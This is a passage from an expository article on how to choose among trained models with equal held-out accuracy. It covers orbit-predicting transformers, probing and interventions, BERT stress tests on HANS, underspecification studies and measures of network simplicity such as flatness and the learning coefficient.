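| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these formulas resembles Newton's law, and three do not contain the distance. The task was not especially hard, because the training data included two labelled points from every test orbit and the masses do not change along an orbit, so only the dependence on distance remained to be inferred. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples from the predictions of an oracle that received the true state and simply averaged the forces of the two most similar training examples.

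Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This conclusion may be too strong, because all five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if no short formula fits the predictions well, the best-fitting one can easily change with the sample. The result is good evidence that the fine-tuned network does not follow Newton's law, but it only weakly supports the claim that the network follows five other laws.

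A smaller test covered three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 points and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law of gravitation appears in many textbooks and web pages.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

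In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning can overwrite the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network's weights unchanged and trained only a linear readout of its activations. The force they read out followed the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90, even for systems outside the training range. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. Fine-tuning had changed the deeper layers so that they no longer carried the planet's speed and distance, which vary along the orbit. The network relied instead on constants such as mass.

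Fine-tuning may have changed how the network predicts orbits, which is a problem for someone who wants to understand the original network. But a developer who plans to fine-tune the network for a new task needs to know how it behaves afterwards, which Vafa and colleagues measured.

Their experiments on the board game Othello show why this could help in choosing a model. They trained five types of network to predict the next move in recorded games, and each network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned the networks to predict which player had more pieces on the board, and accuracy ranged from 79% to 97%. Results on the inductive bias test correlated only loosely with accuracy on this task (about 0.48), but the correlation was 0.96 on a similar task about the edges of the board.

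The Othello results also suggest that networks may learn which moves are legal instead of the full state of the board. After fine-tuning, the networks tended to give similar outputs for different boards that allow the same legal moves. They had been trained only to predict the next move, and distinguishing two such boards does little to improve that prediction.

### Smooth coordinates and noisy training

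In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to three missing inductive biases. One is smoothness, meaning that nearby positions should have similar representations in the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, covering 50 astronomical units (Earth-Sun distances) on either side of the star. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers that starts out random, so neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as bins at opposite ends of the range.

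Training only partly fixed this. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to predict each bin's position from its list of numbers, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. Over 7,000 equally spaced bins, that means a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, slightly more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. The network would struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces, unless it stored positions in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

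To find out when a good map emerges, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on sine waves, with $V$ bins and $D$ training points. The error of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Adding data helped less once the data set was very large, and using more than about 8 numbers per bin hardly helped.

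Giving the network the coordinates themselves is simpler and makes nearby positions similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues think coordinates did worse because errors accumulate when the network generates a long stretch of an orbit from its own predictions. In their experiments, these errors often sent the predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity.

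The remedy is to train with a noisy context. Liu and colleagues added random errors to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to return to the orbit from slightly wrong inputs. A noise level of 0.1 worked best for orbits with a semi-major axis between 0.5 and 2. With well-chosen noise, continuous coordinates gave lower errors than bins at every data size they tried. Without noise, bins could give lower errors when there was plenty of data, which fits what Vafa and colleagues found.

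### Kepler with a long context, Newton with a short one

Even with these two changes, the transformer did not represent the force precisely until Liu and colleagues also shortened its context length, the number of past positions that it can use. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \Delta t^2\, \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t), \qquad \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}) = -GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}}{|\mathbf{r}|^3}.$$

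Here $M$ is the star's mass. The terms $2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1}$ continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term bends the path toward the star. A network given only two positions has to compute this last term, which is proportional to the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths and searched every layer with linear probes, both for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes and the direction in which it points. The best $R^2$ values were approximately:

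| Context length | Force | Parameters of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

An $R^2$ of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variance unexplained and 0.999 leaves 0.1%, so the typical error is ten times as large at 0.9. Liu and colleagues therefore call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context network Keplerian.

The Keplerian network had lower errors than the Newtonian one when generating long stretches of an orbit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an ellipse fitted to many points being less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Anyone choosing between the networks by held-out error would pick the Keplerian one, and a larger held-out test would only make them more confident, so a preference for the Newtonian network needs some other justification.

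The usual argument for preferring the Newtonian network is that a law of force should still work where ellipses fail, for example when a second star passes by. Liu and colleagues offer this as speculation, and there is reason to doubt that their network would extrapolate so well. Every orbit in their data had the same value of $GM$, so the network could learn how strongly one particular star pulls at each position without learning that the pull depends on mass. Around a star twice as heavy, it would presumably predict the old force, because the two positions it sees carry no information about the star's mass. The long-context network sees a hundred positions, which do carry that information, so it at least has a chance of being right.

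The choice of context length also relied on knowing the answer. Liu and colleagues set it to 2 because Newton's equation of motion needs only two successive positions. They describe this as a minimal assumption, and it is much weaker than building in the law of gravity. But researchers in a field without a known law would have no reason based on prediction error to shorten the context, because shortening it made predictions worse.

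### The limits of probing

A probe can detect only what researchers choose to look for. Liu and colleagues looked for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had already described them, and they acknowledge this limitation. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their test, which requires a proposed set of states. If a network predicted orbits in some third way, both methods could show that it matches neither Newton nor Kepler but would not reveal how it makes its predictions.

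Even when a probe can read a quantity from a network's activations, the network may not use it. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy from its activations with an $R^2$ of 1.00. They then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the energy with the same part from a different pendulum state. If the network used this part, its prediction should have shifted towards the other energy. The correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01, so the network apparently didn't use it. For a planet orbiting a star, they could read the energy with an $R^2$ of 0.80, and the correlation was −0.02.

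Liao and Cao compared networks from which they could read the relevant quantity perfectly, and found that two of them differed by a factor of 7.2 in accuracy outside the training range. $R^2$ was 1.00 for every network, so it could not help choose between them, but a measure based on replacing activations had a correlation of 0.97 with that accuracy. Their method can fail to detect that a network uses the quantity, because the network may store it in several places and they overwrite only one.

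The 0.999 for the force also needs careful interpretation. By the equation above, the force is nearly a weighted sum of three successive positions. It can therefore be read from a network that has just calculated the next position and still holds the last two, even if the network didn't use the force to make its prediction. The short context makes a calculation like Newton's plausible, but a more direct test would be to replace the force inside the network and observe the predicted position.

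### Whether two networks learn the same theory

Vafa et al. and Liu et al. mostly compare networks with different designs or data. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) varies only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. Its networks learn an energy-like function of position and velocity for each physical system. A final layer, shared by all systems, predicts acceleration from a weighted sum of 172 terms built mostly from that function's derivatives.

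This design allows two standard formulations of classical mechanics. One uses the Hamiltonian, which is the sum of kinetic and potential energy, and the other uses the Lagrangian, which in simple cases is kinetic energy minus potential energy. Each has its own rule for deriving motion, but where both apply, they give exactly the same motion, so no observation of moving bodies could show that one is right and the other wrong.

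Fu and colleagues answer the question in their title with a qualified yes. They trained 50 networks separately on each of several systems. The weights differed greatly, but when they reduced each network's 172 terms to the one combination that varied most, the results were strongly correlated across most seeds. This is weaker evidence of a shared theory than it seems, because they report that for the simple systems this combination mainly corresponds to the true acceleration. All the networks predict acceleration well, so much of the correlation may come from their accurate predictions rather than from a shared theory.

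Adding physical systems one at a time revealed more about how the networks differed. The first was a mass on a spring, followed by a pendulum, gravity and a relativistic spring. A network trained from one random seed did well on the spring but failed on the pendulum, another failed on gravity, and a third failed on the relativistic spring. The earlier results had not distinguished these networks from the others. Adding varied systems therefore eliminated candidates that more data from the same system would not have. Some networks that had failed on a simple system recovered when they also had to fit harder ones.

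On the spring and the pendulum, over 90% of the networks learned something closer to a Hamiltonian, but from gravity onwards most learned something closer to a Lagrangian. Fu and colleagues say this is not very surprising, because their coordinates prevent the Hamiltonian form from reaching a low error on the harder systems. They also did not use rigorous symbolic regression to identify the formulas the networks had learned.

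### Turning a network into an equation

Symbolic regression can turn a learned model into an explicit theory. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), which applies it to the orbit of Mars, distinguishes several approaches. Some programs fit the coefficients of a fixed list of terms, while others build formulas from smaller parts and keep modifying the best ones. The program in Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark's *AI Feynman* (2019) first trains a neural network on the data, then uses the network to look for simplifications. Given a table of gravitational forces with nine input variables, the program found that some coordinates matter only through their differences and that some factors can be separated out. It used these simplifications to split the problem into smaller ones and find the formula.

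Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the real orbits of 31 solar system bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They used 30 years of data for training and three for validation. Their network calculates an interaction between each pair of bodies, adds up the interactions on each body and divides by an adjustable number that acts as the body's mass. They then tested over 100 million formulas to find one that reproduces the interaction. They scored each formula by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity, measured by its number of terms and operators. The best-scoring formula had the same form as Newton's law.

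Newton's formula also predicted the held-out data better than the network did. The network's accelerations had an error of about 0.2%, but its predicted orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months. The formula's orbits stayed closer over the three validation years. When Lemos and colleagues re-estimated the masses with the formula in place of the network's interaction, the average error in the masses fell from about 9% to 1.6%.

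Lemos and colleagues emphasise how much they had to assume. They built Newton's second and third laws into the network and randomly rotated the data so that the network would not learn to favour any direction in space. Vafa and colleagues did neither, which may explain much of the difference between the results. Other work on real orbits needed similar help. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) first converted the Moon's positions to coordinates in a plane, isolated its cycles and restricted the search to trigonometric formulas.

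A formula obtained in this way is a new model, not just a description of the network. If it predicts better than the network, their outputs must differ somewhere, so the formula's success is a reason to use the formula but doesn't show that the network is safe to use outside its training range. Lemos and colleagues expect their formula to work for whole galaxies and their network to fail there.

### How learned models differ from stated theories

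Astronomers around 1600 had a handful of theories to choose from, each proposed by a person whose reasons others could examine. Training generates candidates automatically, and Fu and colleagues produced 1,000 networks for one experiment just by changing the seed. Nobody can debate that many one by one, so the method for choosing among them has to be one that a computer can apply. The difference is only one of degree, since Lemos and colleagues also had a computer generate and score their formulas, and Kepler tried other curves for Mars before he settled on the ellipse.

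Anyone who reads Copernicus can see that he assumed a moving Earth, but no one can find a network's corresponding assumption by reading its 109 million weights. Some of the network's assumptions are visible in its design, such as a context of two positions, but the design allows many solutions, and the rest of the assumptions are in the weights. Probes can recover at least some of what a network represents, though, and even in Copernicus some things are hard to see. His models contained an equant that he had meant to remove, and readers need analysis to notice it.

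It is also less clear how to measure the complexity of a learned model. Networks of the same design have the same number of weights, so criteria that count parameters cannot distinguish them. One could instead measure properties of the weights, such as their size, or the length of a formula that approximates the network, but these measures can give very different answers. The acceleration of a mass on a spring needs a single term, $-x$ in suitable units, but one of Fu and colleagues' networks used about 42 significant terms for it. Most of these terms rose and fell together, so the network behaved simply even though its weights were complicated. Stated theories have a milder form of this problem, since whether Copernicus's theory looks simpler than Ptolemy's depends on what one counts.

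Stated theories and trained networks differ most in what people can derive from them. Clairaut could work out a comet's return from Newton's law. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained takes positions and returns positions. To get forces from it, they had to train it further on examples of forces, and its answers were wrong. Some stated theories, such as Ptolemy's, are almost as limited. Some networks are less limited, such as the one that Lemos and colleagues built, which can be run on new arrangements of bodies, although its outputs for them are not guaranteed to be accurate.

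Learned models are much easier to test than astronomical theories were. Astronomers waited until 1838 for a convincing measurement of the yearly shift of the stars. By contrast, Vafa and colleagues could fine-tune 100 copies of a network, Liu and colleagues could change the context length and retrain, and Liao and Cao could alter a single quantity inside a network and see the effect. Researchers can also search for inputs on which two candidate models disagree, and run both models on millions of them. For orbits, a simulator then provides the correct answers. Without a source of correct answers, these tests show where the models differ but not which is right.

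## Text classifiers with the same test accuracy

Readers can supply the correct answers for new sentences, so researchers can write sentences on which rival language models are likely to disagree. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) compared 100 copies of BERT this way in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and it became a common starting point for text classifiers. The researchers fine-tuned every copy on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples.

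### One hundred runs of BERT

Each model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, the data set for this task, the premise "You outwitted me" contradicts the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me". All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. If 100 equally accurate models agreed this often, sampling error alone would spread their scores over about 0.9 points. Sampling error could therefore explain most of the observed range of 1.2 points.

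McCoy and colleagues then tested the classifiers on HANS, a stress test, whose inputs are chosen so that models with equal held-out scores give different outputs. In MNLI, a premise that implies the hypothesis often shares many words with it, so a classifier can do well by checking for shared words. HANS includes pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS has only two labels, "implied" and "not implied", so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

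| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| HANS, passive ("The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| HANS, pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut is right | 93% | 98% | 96% |

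Every model recognised nearly all the implied pairs (bottom row), so none was answering "not implied" to everything, which would score 100% on the swapped pairs. The models must therefore differ in how much they use word order.

A stress test can only select among the models that training has produced. Even the best model did poorly on swapped pairs, and all 100 failed on passives, so no choice among them would have fixed either problem. McCoy and colleagues suggest using models with stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

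They attribute the variation to the shape of the loss, which probably has many low points that training is equally likely to reach. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later support from Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that did relatively well on the word-overlap pairs and the models that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Someone could therefore sort the 100 models into two groups without HANS, but would still need a test like HANS to tell which group handles word order better.

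### The same experiment in vision and medicine

D'Amour and colleagues repeated this design in several fields, retraining each model with small changes, usually only a new random seed. Some of their stress tests compare accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from a different source, or alter a single input and check how the output changes. The ± figures below are standard deviations across models.

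| Models | Held-out score | Stress test | Score on the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | 75.9% ± 0.1 | Pixelated photographs | 19.7% ± 2.4 |
| 30 larger image classifiers | 86.2% ± 0.1 | Photographs with altered contrast | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | Reliance on gender stereotypes | 0.3 to 0.7 |
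| 100 models that work out what a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% | Reliance on gender stereotypes | 0.26 to 0.51 |

One test of whether the similarity models relied on gender stereotypes compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The test covered many professions and correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignores gender would have a correlation near zero. Held-out accuracy was only weakly related to this correlation, so a model could be accurate without relying strongly on stereotypes.

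For the language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues also trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The pretraining seed also affected stress-test results, even after fine-tuning. On MNLI and HANS, they got much the same result as McCoy and colleagues, with a rank correlation of only 0.07 between accuracy on the two datasets.

Another experiment used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors order more blood tests for patients they are worried about, so the timing of a test helps predict the injury but may mean something different in another hospital. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed some of the tests, 15 models with similar held-out scores became less accurate and their scores varied more. These changes altered the decisions of two models that differed only in seed, but mostly for different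 patients or times in each model. A model trained without the time stamp had the same held-out performance, so developers could remove this source of error.

The evidence from medical images is weaker. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar camera than on the standard test, but there were only 287 such images. Ten models for skin conditions varied across skin types, but sampling error could easily explain this for three of the four types examined. For the fourth, the p-value was 0.03, but at least one result that extreme would occur by chance in about 11% of sets of four tests.

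### Information from outside the data

A simulated epidemic shows most simply how outside information can break a tie. In the standard model that D'Amour and colleagues use, infections at first grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which one infected person infects others and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ the rate is 0.3 per day, and with $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 20$ it is also 0.3. The two versions predict almost the same early case counts, but at the peak about 23% of the population is infected at once in one version and 58% in the other. More early case counts would barely help. A clinical study of how long patients stay infectious would settle the question.

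D'Amour and colleagues propose a similar way to choose between tied models. Developers would first state what the application requires, for example that predicted kidney risk should not depend on the hour of a blood test. They would then build a stress test for that requirement and use its results to choose among the top-scoring models. This need not reduce held-out accuracy if one of those models already meets the requirement, as the model without time stamps did. But if none does, as with BERT and passives, developers need different training data or a different training method.

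### When the validation winner is a matter of luck

Developers usually choose among runs by their scores on a validation set, which is held-out data reserved for this purpose. A separate test set gives a final estimate. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task. The best 15% of runs by validation score beat the average run by only 0.09% on the test set. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation over the whole data source was only 0.21 points, so most of the apparent differences were due to chance. For the larger version of BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the runs did differ in quality and validation scores were more informative.

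Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found the same problem in medical imaging. They trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of data set and network design, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable from the best model for their combination, and validation scores predicted test scores poorly. The diagnosis changed with the starting weights for 1.2% to 50% of images, depending on the combination.

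In one group of models for breast ultrasound, accuracy varied by up to 16 points, but there were too few images to rule out chance. These models are statistically tied, which is different from the tie between BERT models that handle word order differently.

Lockfisch and colleagues found that on two of five data sets, using a larger network raised accuracy by 4.4 points and raised the share of images on which all 50 models agreed by 10 to 13 points. On the other three, accuracy and agreement hardly changed. Every group of models also misdiagnosed some images unanimously, so agreement does not prove that a diagnosis is correct.

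The source of randomness affects how models differ. Apicella and colleagues varied the starting weights, the order of examples, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They then compared which input features the models relied on when the models gave the same label. On tabular data, models with different starting weights generally had the least overlap in their most important features, while on images the effects of the three sources differed less. Two models can therefore agree on an example for different reasons, as the colour and shape rules can.

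### Predicting a network's rule from its attention

If models differ internally, developers might be able to choose between them without testing them on unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this on 270 small transformers that label strings of parentheses. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Two rules fit all the training data:

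- The counting rule gives "yes" if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- The nesting rule also requires $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no parenthesis closes before it opens.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", which satisfy only the counting rule. On these strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 answered "yes" whenever the string began with an opening parenthesis. This third rule mislabels half of the ordinary "no" strings, so these networks must have used something else on familiar inputs. The remaining 158 were less consistent.

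Li and colleagues found that the effect of weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, depended on the number of layers in the network. Weight decay made networks with one or three layers more likely to count and networks with two layers more likely to follow the nesting rule. A developer who wanted the nesting rule therefore could not have relied on a general preference for small weights.

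They looked for internal evidence in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each earlier symbol contributes to a later calculation. In some heads, attention at the end of the string separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from all other positions. They searched for these "hierarchical" heads using only ordinary held-out strings. Of the networks that had one, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings, but 32% of the networks that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

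Li and colleagues also made predictions for networks they had set aside. The figures below give the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen other network, so 0.5 is chance.

| Basis of the prediction | Similar training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
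| Training settings alone (depth, number of heads, weight decay) | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Training settings were the best guide when similar networks were available, but they cannot separate runs that differ only in seed, which was the problem with BERT. A second experiment, closer to that case, used 79 language models trained with identical settings to turn statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model might correctly move "does" to the front or wrongly move "doesn't" because it comes first. Heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary predicted which models would get this right. Their score of 0.76 is clearly better than chance but still means that about one in four pairs of models is ranked wrongly.

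An attention head whose presence predicts that a network follows a rule does not necessarily help the network follow it. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to attend equally to every earlier symbol, networks with one type of hierarchical head followed the nesting rule less often, and networks with another type followed it more often. The second type therefore interfered with the rule, even though its presence predicted that a network would follow it. The same intervention had almost no effect in the question task.

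In Liao and Cao's comparison of networks, by contrast, only interventions were informative, because the readings were perfect for every network. Only some networks had hierarchical heads. Neither result shows that one kind of internal evidence is generally better. Interventions on familiar inputs can also mislead. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 points on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated (0.24) with the effect on the new strings.

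The main limitation is that Li and colleagues needed the stress test to establish the link between heads and rules. A developer who already has that test can run it on each candidate. Internal evidence is most useful when developers can run the test on similar models but running it on the candidate would be too expensive or dangerous. Li and colleagues also warn that individual heads matter less in larger models, and that real tasks rarely come with a known list of possible rules.

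### The limits of stress tests

To write a stress test, someone usually has to suspect a particular difference between the models. HANS, for example, was written to test the suspicion that models were matching words. A test can also reveal a difference nobody was looking for, as the parentheses strings did with the first-symbol rule, but only if its inputs happen to make the models behave differently. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers could use a network's internal signals to generate tests for failures that nobody has specified. If that works, researchers would be less dependent on suspecting a failure in advance, though people would still have to judge which behaviour is wrong.

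Developers can also deliberately train models to differ. Teney and colleagues add a penalty that pushes models trained together to respond to different features of the input. Three of their models for answering questions about pictures gave identical answers on most training and validation examples while relying on different parts of the picture. Training models this way can reveal an ambiguity nobody had thought of, but choosing between them still requires outside information. In *A 6 or a 9?* (2025), Zuin and Veloso instead group equally accurate models by the features they rely on and by their responses to altered test data, then combine contrasting models.

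A model's accuracy on one stress test is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. Among the 100 BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues trained to classify sentence pairs, accuracy on HANS had correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with accuracy on tests of negation, spelling errors, numerical reasoning and similar difficulties. The best of 100 models on one test is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.1, that model would be only about a quarter of a standard deviation above average on another test.

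Repeated use also makes a stress test less informative. Suppose 100 models would each get 60% of all swapped pairs right, and a developer tests them on 500 pairs. If their errors are independent, the top model will score about 65.5% by luck. A fresh set of swapped pairs would correct this estimate. But if developers keep using swapped pairs to choose their data, settings and seeds, they will eventually have many models that pass. These models will tie on the stress test as they did on the original held-out set, and more swapped pairs will not separate them. This is a reason to keep building new kinds of test, which D'Amour and colleagues prefer to a fixed set of benchmarks.

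## Simplicity measures for language models with the same loss

Stress tests take work to write and can miss differences that nobody thought to test for. Developers would save effort if they could predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from some property of the network itself. Simplicity is the usual candidate. AIC and BIC measure it by counting parameters, but all 100 copies of BERT had the same number of parameters, so comparing networks like these requires a different measure of simplicity.

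Some researchers use simplicity to predict which solution training will find among the many that fit the data, and others use it as a reason to prefer one trained network to another. There is fairly good evidence that simplicity predicts what training finds. This evidence gives little reason to prefer the simpler network, because the simple solution that training finds may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

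### Five ways to measure simplicity

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For fine-tuned networks, the norm of the change from the original weights is often more informative, because every candidate started from the same weights.

Flatness means that the loss $L$ rises little when the weights change slightly. Suppose someone adds independent random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight of a network at a minimum of the loss. The average loss then rises by about

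$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. Its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, is the sum of the loss's curvatures along the individual weights. A flat solution has a low trace and a sharp one has a high trace.

Compressed size is the number of bits needed to store a network after removing or rounding as many weights as possible without raising the loss much. It is a practical version of description length. For a fine-tuned network, only the change needs to be stored, and it can be very small. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. At rank 1, the change in a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

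The local learning coefficient comes from the statistician Sumio Watanabe's theory of models with redundant parameters. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's. For small $\varepsilon$, $V(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If a network has one weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the settings within $\varepsilon$ cover a width of $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. Making $\varepsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first width by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10. A model with a lower coefficient counts as simpler. A model with $k$ parameters and no redundancy has a coefficient of $k/2$, so the coefficient generalises BIC's parameter count.

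The last measure is the share of random weight settings that produce a given function. In the coloured-objects example, the score is again $w_c \times \text{colour} + w_s \times \text{shape}$, with both features coded as ±1. Suppose we draw both weights at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. Of the draws that label red squares "yes" and blue circles "no", half follow colour on the other objects and half follow shape, so the two rules remain tied. If colour is coded as ±2 instead, the colour rule's share rises to about 70%. Like the weight penalty, this measure therefore depends on the choice of units.

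### Rescaling the weights

Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can make it much sharper without changing any of its outputs. For example, suppose a network with two weights returns $a \times \max(0, bx)$, its only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Any positive $a$ and $b$ with $ab = 1$ fit exactly, and all of these networks compute the same function. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness, is $a^2 + b^2$, which in this case is also the squared weight norm. It is 2 for $a = b = 1$ and about 100 for $a = 0.1$ and $b = 10$. Flatness and the weight norm therefore depend on the particular weights as well as the function they compute.

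One remedy is adaptive sharpness, which makes the noise in each weight proportional to the weight's size. The trace then becomes $a^2b^2 + b^2a^2 = 2$ for both networks. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that one version of this measure is unaffected by the main rescalings of modern image networks. This version still depends on the overall scale of a classifier's scores. If a classifier already labels every training example correctly, scaling up its scores makes it more confident, which reduces its loss and sharpness without changing any label. Developers can correct for this by dividing the scores by their spread.

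Dinh's objection is strongest for comparisons between arbitrary networks. Flatness may still be informative about networks trained in the same way, because training does not set the scale of the weights arbitrarily.

### How training favours some solutions

Weight decay multiplies every weight at each step by a number slightly below 1, such as 0.9999. If a combination of weights has no effect on the training loss, nothing counteracts the shrinkage, and only about 5% of it remains after 30,000 steps. Weight decay therefore removes whatever the training data do not support, even if it would have been useful elsewhere.

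Early stopping keeps a network close to its starting weights. Near a minimum, each gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ covers a fraction $\eta h$ of the remaining distance to the minimum in a direction where the loss has curvature $h$. With $\eta = 0.1$, fifty steps cover more than 99% of the distance where $h = 1$ but only about 5% where $h = 0.01$. If a developer stops fine-tuning at that point, the network's weights are still close to the original model's in every direction that has little effect on the loss.

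The learning rate also limits the curvature of the minima where training can settle. If $\eta h$ is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it had left to cover, and the weights move away. With a learning rate of 0.01, training therefore cannot settle at a minimum whose curvature is above 200 in any direction.

These effects depend on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) call the optimiser an implicit prior, because it influences which of the equally accurate functions training returns. They trained each of four network designs with each of three optimisers to forecast how much the prices of large American stocks would fluctuate the next day. On 564,795 held-out observations, the errors were statistically indistinguishable in 59 of the 66 pairwise comparisons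 between the 12 combinations of design and optimiser.

Cortesi and colleagues then retrained every design with each optimiser, using the same starting weights and data order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either optimiser with new random seeds. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, although the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. When the forecasts were used to choose a portfolio, two networks of the same design gave almost the same return for the risk taken, but one required 55% more trading, which could be costly.

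The experiment used stock prices rather than language, and for transformers, switching between the optimisers Adam and Muon changed the predictions no more than rerunning the training did. It still shows that a developer can adopt a prior without meaning to. Engineers usually choose Adam because it trains quickly, which is no reason to think that the models it tends to produce suit stock prices.

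Another of their experiments shows that flatness can reflect the training settings. They took one network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), cut the learning rate to a tenth, and continued training. The largest curvature rose from about 29 to 85 while the loss kept falling. Large steps had kept the network out of sharper regions, so its earlier flatness did not mean it had settled in a flat minimum. Some of the other networks responded weakly or not at all.

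### Equal pretraining loss, different accuracy on later tasks

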